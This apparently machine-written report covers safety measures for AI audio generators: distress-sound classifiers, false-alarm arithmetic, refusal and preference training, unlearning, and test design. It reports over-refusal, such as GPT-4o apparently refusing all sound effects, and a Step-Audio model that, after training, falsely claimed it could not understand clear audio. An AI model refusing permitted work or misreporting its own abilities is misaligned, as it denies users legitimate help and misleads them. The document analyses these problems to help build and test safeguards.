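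Most of these results come from spoken sentences, where words can distract a model from the voice. Models might do better with a scream, because it contains no words, and newer models may also have improved. But vocal-sound benchmarks don't always include the most relevant cases. *Xing-Audio-NVVASR* (2026), for example, left out recordings with continuous crying because its format could represent only brief events.

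A developer can't rely on a model's apparent confidence to find its mistakes. Abdoli and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four Gemini models and found that 92% to 100% of wrong answers were worded confidently. Asking a model to rate quality doesn't solve the problem either. *NVMOS* (Mai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini's ratings of laughs, sighs and coughs were inconsistent with those of three acoustic experts.

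Given this evidence, it would make sense to use a waveform classifier to identify the type of sound and a language model to interpret the request. A developer who does use an audio model as a judge should first compare its answers with those of human listeners. The test should include plenty of calm recordings, because a model that always answers "pain" would get a perfect score on a test with only painful sounds.

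### Recognising a scream is not recognising harm

In its definition of screaming for AudioSet, Google says the sound often indicates "fear, pain, surprise, joy, anger, etc." A classifier that learned this definition perfectly would correctly give a high score to a child screaming on a rollercoaster, but it would be a mistake to treat that score as a detection of harm.

Neither more specific labels nor more training data would solve the problem, because the same audio file can be used in a horror film or a fake kidnapping call, and nothing in the sound distinguishes the two uses.

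*WESR* combines giggles, chuckles and crowd laughter into one category when it scores models, so a model could recognise every laugh without distinguishing friendly laughs from cruel ones.

Hard benign examples can show how often a filter wrongly flags harmless clips. AudioSafetyBench's English set for testing judgements of spoken content has 4,275 of these examples and 4,275 unsafe clips. *AudioGuard* doesn't separately report how many harmless non-speech clips its filter flagged, the figure a sound-effects company would most need.

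Background sounds can make threatening words harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of whether audio models refuse too much, combines alarming speech with sounds that explain it. In a sample, human reviewers judged 92.0% of the spoken parts harmful on their own, but 95.3% of the complete clips harmless. A wordless scream may instead need words to explain it, such as a line of dialogue or a written request.

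Music is a hard case for a distress filter because some singers scream, and a filter trained without such music might flag whole albums. *Scream Detection in Heavy Metal Music* (2022) trained classifiers to sort passages into six classes, including several kinds of scream. The classifiers could recognise ordinary singing and passages without vocals, but they often confused one type of scream with another, and the best was right only 45.5% of the time.

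A developer testing a distress filter could also test it on harmless sounds such as fans celebrating a goal, a tennis player's grunts, a hungry baby and a woman giving birth in a television drama. For a gunfire filter, fireworks and a backfiring motorcycle are obvious choices. It's best to pair each with a harmful sound that is as similar as possible. If the filter can't tell the two sounds in each pair apart, it needs information from outside the recording.

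### Why most alarms will be false

A test set usually contains many harmful clips, but most sounds that people generate are harmless. A classifier that is accurate on the test set can therefore produce mostly false alarms in use.

Suppose a service generates a million clips and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful clips and 999,000 harmless ones. If the classifier catches 90% of the harmful clips and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the results are:

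| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags, about 1.8%, are correct. A reviewer would examine 56 clips on average to find one harmful sound. At 20 seconds per clip, reviewing all the flags would take about 280 hours. If the service automatically blocked every flagged clip, it would block one in twenty harmless sounds.

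The same classifier would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless clips, because the share of its flags that are right depends on the mix of clips it checks. With 1,000 of each, it would flag 900 harmful clips and 50 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right.

In general, if *p* is the share of clips that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful clips the classifier catches, and *w* the share of harmless clips it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

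*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Catching more harmful clips helps very little here. If the classifier caught all 1,000, only 2% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but half the flags would be right only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about 0.09% of harmless clips (one in 1,100). A developer would need thousands of harmless clips that are hard to classify to measure such a low rate.

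A single accuracy figure, such as AudioGuard's 0.876, isn't enough for this calculation because it combines misses with false alarms. Developers should publish the two rates separately, along with an estimate of how common harmful clips are in the product.

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between products. In a service that makes automated phone calls to strangers, as many as one in 50 clips might contain harmful distress sounds. About 27% of the clips flagged by the same classifier would then be harmful. Blocking clips automatically could therefore be reasonable in calls but not in a sound designer's editing software.

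### Using the request, the account and the destination

The most useful additional information is usually the user's request. If the user asked for "a crowd screaming on a rollercoaster", a high distress score is expected. A request for "sobbing that will convince my ex I've been in an accident" is a reason to refuse. A request for only "woman sobbing" helps much less.

An account's history can show patterns that no single clip reveals. Someone who uploads a different private person's voice every hour and generates sobbing in each one deserves a closer look. A large number of screams isn't suspicious in itself, because a games studio might need hundreds in a day. New accounts have no history, and keeping long records of what people generate reduces their privacy.

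Finally, the developer may know where the sound is going, at least when its own product plays it in a conversation or phone call.

AudioGuard's AND rule could include this information with a few extra conditions. For distress sounds, a developer might write:

1. Block the clip if distress is at least 0.5 and the user has uploaded a real person's voice without permission.
2. Send the clip for review if distress is at least 0.5 and the system will play it in a phone call.
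3. Otherwise allow the clip.

These rules wouldn't restrict most horror films or depend on a classifier telling fear from joy. The developer would still have to confirm permission for uploaded voices, because a sound score can't show whether permission was given.

Checking context can also make the number of false alarms manageable. Suppose a further check of the 50,850 flagged clips keeps 90% of the harmful ones and dismisses 98% of the harmless ones. That would leave 810 correct flags and 999 false ones, raising the share of correct flags from 1.8% to almost 45%. The check would also dismiss 90 harmful clips. These rates are hypothetical, and the check would do worse against people who disguise their requests.

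### Errors across cultures

A filter can have a low false alarm rate overall and still block one group's sounds far more often than another's. At weddings in parts of Africa and the Middle East, women express joy with ululation, a loud, high-pitched trill that a classifier could easily mistake for screaming. Loud wailing is a normal part of mourning in some communities. If such sounds are rare in the training data, the classifier may learn to treat them as distress, or miss real distress that doesn't sound like the examples it was trained on.

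AudioGuard's results don't show how serious this problem is. The researchers tested 17 languages, but only in the transcript branch. TextGuard's F1 was 0.862 in English and 0.562 in Hindi. The researchers didn't report SoundGuard's performance by the country where a cry or scream was recorded.

Preparing the test data can also introduce bias. *VoxSafeBench* used Whisper to filter its spoken clips, which removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, but at most 5.3% of those in any variety of Chinese. A developer who used a similar filter could have fewer test clips from the speakers their system handles worst.

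To find such differences, a developer can collect harmless recordings in each market, ask local listeners to label them, and compare the rates of false alarms. The developer needs about 435 harmless clips from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the classifier wrongly flags 10% of one group's sounds but only 5% of another's. If the rates differ, raising the distress threshold for everyone would reduce false alarms but also make the classifier miss more real cries, so it's better to retrain it with more examples of the sounds it confuses.

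## Training a model to refuse a sound, and testing that it does

A classifier can only check a sound after a model has made it. Training acts before then, but what a developer can train depends on how the sound comes about. A user may ask a voice assistant for a harmful sound, or the assistant may add a laugh that nobody requested. A text-to-audio model has no way to explain a refusal because it answers every prompt with audio.

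| Source of the sound | What a developer can work on |
|---|---|
| A request in words to an assistant | Examples of refusals and of harmless requests granted |
| A sound the assistant adds unasked | Examples of good replies, and people's ratings of the audio |
| A description typed into a text-to-audio model | The training data, the sounds the model can still make, and a check on the prompt |

### Requests in words

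When someone uses words to request a sound, refusal training works much as it does for text. The main difference is that a voice assistant learns to reply in audio, for example with a calm voice that declines and offers something else.

The training examples should include harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. If every example that mentions sobbing ends in a refusal, the model will probably learn to refuse any request for sobbing. A request for sobbing to frighten a parent therefore needs a harmless counterpart, such as a request for the same sobbing in a radio play, with the requested sound as the target reply.

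OpenAI took a similar approach to a different problem with GPT-4o. It trained the model to refuse to identify people from their voices but still name the sources of famous quotations. According to OpenAI, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%. Training can thus improve both, although the final model still mishandled about one permitted request in six.

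### What the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-Live measure

The best evidence that refusals transfer from text to audio also comes from GPT-4o. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech, played them to the model, and graded a transcript of each reply with the classifier it used for text. It published the results in two versions of the system card with the same date but different scores.

| Version | Measure | Text | Audio |
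|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Avoided unsafe replies | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Web | Avoided refusing harmless requests | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| PDF | Avoided unsafe replies | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| PDF | Avoided refusing harmless requests | 0.81 | 0.82 |

In both versions, the text and audio scores are within two points of each other. This is good evidence that a model trained to refuse written requests for dangerous instructions will also refuse spoken ones. The scores don't measure whether a model will refuse to scream, because a reply consisting only of a scream would probably count as safe. OpenAI acknowledges that a transcript can miss sound effects and background noises.

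OpenAI's footnote suggests that GPT-4o may refuse sound effects in general, which is not very reassuring. A model that refuses to imitate rain as well as gunfire has learned to avoid imitating sounds rather than to avoid the harm some of them can cause.

GPT-Live's tests from 2026 include a category for gore. On spoken prompts that OpenAI generated from its policies, the share of safe responses rose from 0.61 for the previous voice model to 0.97 for GPT-Live-1. For the smaller versions of the two models, it rose from 0.80 to 0.96. OpenAI aimed these prompts at the areas where it expected its existing models to do worst, so the gain may be larger than it would be on a neutral set of requests. There is no gore score for prompts from real users.

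OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders judged these replies from the audio or from a transcript. Even if they used the audio, a score for gore doesn't measure wordless sounds separately. A model could reliably decline to describe a stabbing but still groan convincingly when a user asked it to play the victim.

### Sounds nobody asked for

If an assistant giggles while a user describes a bereavement, there is no request to refuse, so training has to change how the reply sounds. One way is to train it on examples of replies that sound right. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o's voice by using recordings in the approved voices as target replies in its later training, but the model still occasionally imitated a user's voice. Examples of calm replies to sad stories might similarly make misplaced laughter rare without eliminating it.

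Another way is *preference training*, in which people compare two replies and the developer trains the model to favour the one they chose. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

*L* = −log σ(*β*[*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)])

Here *w* is the reply people preferred and *l* is the one they rejected. The quantity *r* is the logarithm of the factor by which the reply's probability has changed since this training began. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

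An audio language model builds a reply from small units called tokens, and *r* adds up a contribution from each one. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a model whose replies mix text tokens with audio tokens. When the developers applied DPO to both kinds of token, the words and the audio sometimes stopped matching. They suspected that the training had damaged the model's ability to produce speech, so they left the audio tokens out of the sum.

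This fix has a drawback for wordless sound. If two replies contain the same words but one includes a cruel laugh, leaving out the audio tokens makes *r*(*w*) and *r*(*l*) almost equal. The loss is then about log 2, or 0.69, whichever reply people preferred, so the model learns almost nothing about the laugh.

A developer could keep the audio tokens and mark only the part of the reply that people objected to. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) does this for timing and pronunciation errors, and criticises earlier methods for judging only whole utterances. The same technique could mark half a second of laughter in an otherwise good answer, though this extrapolates from speech errors.

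Raters also need to know whether they are judging the words or the wordless sounds. The survey *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) reports that the developers of Step-Audio, a voice model, collected human ratings from 1 to 5 that covered safety, naturalness and instruction following. A low safety score could reflect either the words or the way the model laughed, so a separate rating for wordless sounds would be more useful.

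The survey also reports that after one round of such training, Step-Audio's model began asking users to repeat themselves or telling them it couldn't understand clear audio. A safety test could easily count these replies as harmless, although in practice they are refusals.

### Text-to-audio models

A text-to-audio model could return silence for a forbidden prompt, but the user would probably think it had broken. So the product around the model has to refuse, usually by checking the prompt and showing a message. However, *AUTEUR* (2026), a study of text-to-audio models, found that prompt checks do not reliably predict the resulting sound.

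*TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how ten text-to-audio models respond to prompts for harmful sounds. Its 300 prompts cover five categories: hate, violence and self-harm, sexual sounds, shocking sounds, and illegal activity. Half were adapted from a test for image generators. Each model produced one clip per prompt, and people labelled each clip toxic, non-toxic or uncertain. The share of toxic clips ranged from 69.7% for AudioLDM to 95.0% for Tango 2.

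AudioLDM's lower rate may reflect poor voice generation rather than safety. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave the models prompts about people making sounds and used software to identify the gender of the voices. The software found no recognisable gender in 75.3% of AudioLDM's clips, which they interpret as a sign of weak speech synthesis. A model that can't produce a convincing human voice will also fail to produce a convincing moan. The researchers suggest that differences in content filtering explain some of the variation between models, but their test can't distinguish a model that filters a sound from one that can't make it.

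Preference training can make a model produce more harmful sound when safety isn't one of the preferences, as happened with Tango 2. *T2A-Feedback* (2025) explains that Tango 2's developers used software to rank clips from the original Tango by how well they matched their prompts, then trained on the rankings. In a test of 300 clips from each model, 85.0% of Tango's clips were toxic, compared with 95.0% of Tango 2's. The true difference is probably between 5 and 15 percentage points. The training made the model better at following instructions, and all the test prompts asked for something harmful. It doesn't seem to have broken a safeguard, since Tango already complied with most of the prompts.

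*T2A-Feedback* trains on finer judgements, such as whether each requested sound occurs and whether the sounds are in the right order. A developer who used either method for safety would have to add ratings that penalise prohibited sounds, or the model would get better at making them.

The labels in *TTA-Bench* are much broader than the draft rule for distress sounds. The labelling instructions gave screams, moans, explosions and gunshots as examples of toxic audio, so an ordinary horror effect would count. Five people produced 6,714 labels for 3,000 clips. Each clip got two labels, and more only if those two disagreed, so the first two must have agreed on at least 76% of the clips. This is respectable agreement about whether a sound is unpleasant, but the draft rule depends on whether someone means to misuse it.

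### Filtering the training data

A developer could also leave harmful sounds out of the training data. Developers may already remove many wordless sounds from speech models' training data to improve quality. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) describes a filter for a large speech collection that discards clips that have unusually little speech, are noisy, or have transcripts that don't match. The filter detects speech with Silero, the program that caused Whisper to lose so many whispered words. Models trained with the worst 15% of clips removed generally did better than models trained with the worst 50% removed. This result concerns speech quality, but it suggests that aggressive filtering can remove useful variety.

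The clearest measurements of filtering training data for safety come from image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained them on data with different amounts of unsafe material. Models trained on no unsafe material still produced some unsafe images. Using a safer version of the component that interprets the prompt reduced the rate to 9.6%. Filtering had a negligible effect on image quality.

Later training can undo part of the benefit. When the researchers trained their models further on pictures that all their automated judges considered safe, every model produced unsafe output more often. They suggest that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic in general. If sound models behave the same way, a developer who filters out screams and then trains on high-quality film audio should measure the rate of unsafe output again.

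Filtering also works poorly for sounds whose harm depends on how they are used. OpenAI says of training data in general that filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context, so most of its effective safety work comes after the initial training. A scream in a training clip may come from a comedy, and filtering out screams would prevent every filmmaker from generating them. Filtering makes much more sense for sounds that a policy prohibits regardless of purpose, such as emergency alert tones and sexual content involving a child's voice.

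### Removing a sound from a trained model

A developer can try to remove what an existing model has learned. Researchers call this *unlearning*, or *concept erasure* when the target is a general idea such as "scream" instead of particular recordings. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried unlearning on MusicGen, a model that turns descriptions into music. They wanted the model to forget roughly 500 recordings from its training data without losing its general ability.

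Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters *θ* to reduce its loss *L*. One of their methods, gradient ascent, reverses the direction for the music to forget:

*θ* ← *θ* + *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

The gradient ∇*L* points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Their other method paired descriptions of the unwanted music with random recordings, to break the link between the descriptions and that music.

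The researchers measured the results with Fréchet audio distance, which is higher when generated audio sounds less like a reference collection. Ideally, the distance would rise sharply for the music the model was meant to forget and stay the same for other music.

| Model | Music to forget | Other music |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 4.91 |
| After gradient ascent | 3.87 | 9.46 |
| After random pairing | 3.88 | 9.93 |

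Instead, the distance rose by about 16% for the music the model was meant to forget and roughly doubled for everything else. Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't work when applied directly to music generators. But they used the smallest version of MusicGen, and forgetting particular songs is a different task from forgetting a kind of sound. A method designed for screams might do better.

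Work on voices has been more successful. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) defines what it means for a text-to-speech model to forget a person. Given a sample of that person's voice, the model should read the text in a different voice, and the replacement shouldn't be so consistent that someone could trace it back to them. For everyone else, the model should work as before. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) do this without retraining the model, by adjusting its internal activity as it generates speech. They report that the method also works for people who weren't in the training data, and that it preserves emotion.

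Preserving emotion helps most users, but it also means a sob would still sound like a sob. Such a method could stop a criminal from copying a daughter's voice, but it wouldn't prevent the older version of the fraud, which works with a stranger's scream.

No one seems to have published an attempt to remove screams or gunshots from a text-to-audio model. Encouragingly, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) traced qualities such as vocals, mood and instruments to single layers in three audio generators. If distress is similarly concentrated, a developer would at least know which layer to change.

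Results from video are better than those from music. *CleanVideo* (2026) reports that software detected most of the erased objects, such as churches or golf balls, less than 5% of the time, while the models still produced other objects correctly more than 68% of the time. But *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) found that concepts erased from image generators can often still be recovered from inside the model, so a model that no longer produces screams in a test may still be able to.

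The choice of measure can also make a bad method look good. *EraseAnything++* (2026) notes that one popular measure of video consistency improves as a video becomes a still picture, so a method that removes a concept by removing all movement scores well. Similarly, an audio model that answers every prompt with a dull hum would do very well on a test that only counts screams.

Even a perfect erasure of screams would also remove all the ones that the draft rule allows.

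### Designing a test

A useful test groups requests by the rule's categories rather than by type of sound, because the same sob can be acceptable in one case and unacceptable in another. For every request the model should refuse, the test needs a harmless one that asks for a similar sound.

| What the rule prohibits | Should refuse or avoid | Should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Making someone believe a person is in danger | Sobbing to convince a father that his son is hurt | The same sobbing for a radio thriller |
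| Frightening or humiliating a particular person | A scream to leave on a former partner's voicemail | A scream for a haunted house |
| Imitating a real person without permission | Groans in a colleague's voice, from a recording made secretly | Groans in the user's own voice |
| Distress sounds in reply to real suffering | A gasp of terror after a user describes a car crash | The same gasp in a horror game the user started |

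The last row covers sounds the assistant adds without being asked, so its test is a conversation with no request for a sound. A similar set could test for misplaced laughter, which a rule about distress doesn't cover.

The requests should vary in wording, language and speaker. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's safety behaviour was consistent across 27 human voices and three synthetic ones, but also saw anecdotal signs that it got worse with background noise, echoes and interruptions. A test that used only clean studio speech would miss any such decline. Running each test twice also helps, once with the outer filters off to measure the training and once with them on to measure the product.

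The model should answer each request several times, because its output varies. If it produces a prohibited sound in 10% of attempts at a request, a single attempt will miss the problem 90% of the time. Five attempts will reveal it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and ten attempts 65% of the time. *TTA-Bench* used one clip per prompt for each model, which is enough to compare averages but not to find requests that a model fails only occasionally.

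People should judge the clips, because audio language models are unreliable judges of distress and sometimes report sounds that aren't there. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a model described a goat in a recording of talking and water. Classifiers like *AudioGuard* can help sort the clips.

Listeners should first describe what they hear in each clip without seeing the request, so that a word like "scream" in the prompt doesn't influence them. They can then read the request and decide whether the reply broke the rule. A developer could recruit twelve listeners, four in each of three countries, and report results by country as well as in total. If one group hears grief where the others hear singing, the developer should find out why before counting the clip as a failure or a success.

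The listeners should also record what the model did instead of producing the sound. It might explain its refusal, stay silent, make an unrelated noise or claim not to have understood. All four prevent the harmful sound, but only an explained refusal lets an honest user know what happened.

Listeners need warnings, breaks, control over the volume and the freedom to stop without losing pay. The developer can cap the loudness of every clip beforehand. One person can quickly confirm that a reply contains only a spoken refusal, so the other eleven don't have to hear it. The test should exclude sexual content involving children, because generating it could be a crime even for a researcher. A developer should leave that area to specialists with legal advice.

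### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the model answers 300 harmful requests and never produces a prohibited sound. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that probability falls to 5%:

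(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. A few failures raise the limit considerably:

| Failures in 300 trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

After one failure, the developer would need 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to claim a rate below 1%.

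The trials have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same request usually aren't. Sixty requests with five attempts each make 300 clips, but if the model responds to each request the same way every time, they count as only 60 trials, and the limit rises to 4.9%. A simple solution is to use 300 different requests with five attempts each, and count a request as a failure if any of its five clips breaks the rule. A clean result then means fewer than about 1% of such requests would produce a prohibited sound within five attempts.

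Each category needs its own 300 requests. If a developer spreads 300 requests evenly over six categories and sees no failures, the limit on the failure rate for any one category is 5.8%, because it was tested with only 50 requests. Missed sounds matter less, since if the listeners catch only 90% of prohibited sounds, the limit for 300 requests rises from 1.0% to just 1.1%.

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the requests before seeing the results. If the developer retrains the model on its failures and repeats the same test, a clean result proves very little, so the second test needs new requests. The limit also doesn't apply to people who deliberately look for weaknesses, since their requests won't resemble a random draw from the test set.

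### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every sound effect would pass the harmful half of this test perfectly. It would also refuse all 300 matched harmless requests, so a developer should always publish the two results together.

A blanket ban can still be reasonable for a short time, like OpenAI's early ban on singing, or in a narrow product, such as an appointment-booking assistant, where few people need screams. But a ban is impossible for a company that sells sound effects, and it no longer fits general voice assistants, now that OpenAI shows developers how to make GPT-Live giggle, gasp and sob.

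Even a 5% refusal rate on harmless requests matters, because when harmful requests are rare, the model turns away far more honest users than dishonest ones. The test can measure such a rate fairly well, since 15 refusals among 300 harmless requests would put the true rate between about 3% and 8%.

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If all 15 refusals came from the 30 requests about medical training, the model would be wrongly refusing half the nurses and almost no one else. The developer can fix this by adding examples from those users to the training set, with the requested sound as the target reply. When the model refuses, the product should show which rule applies and let the user explain the purpose or ask for a review.
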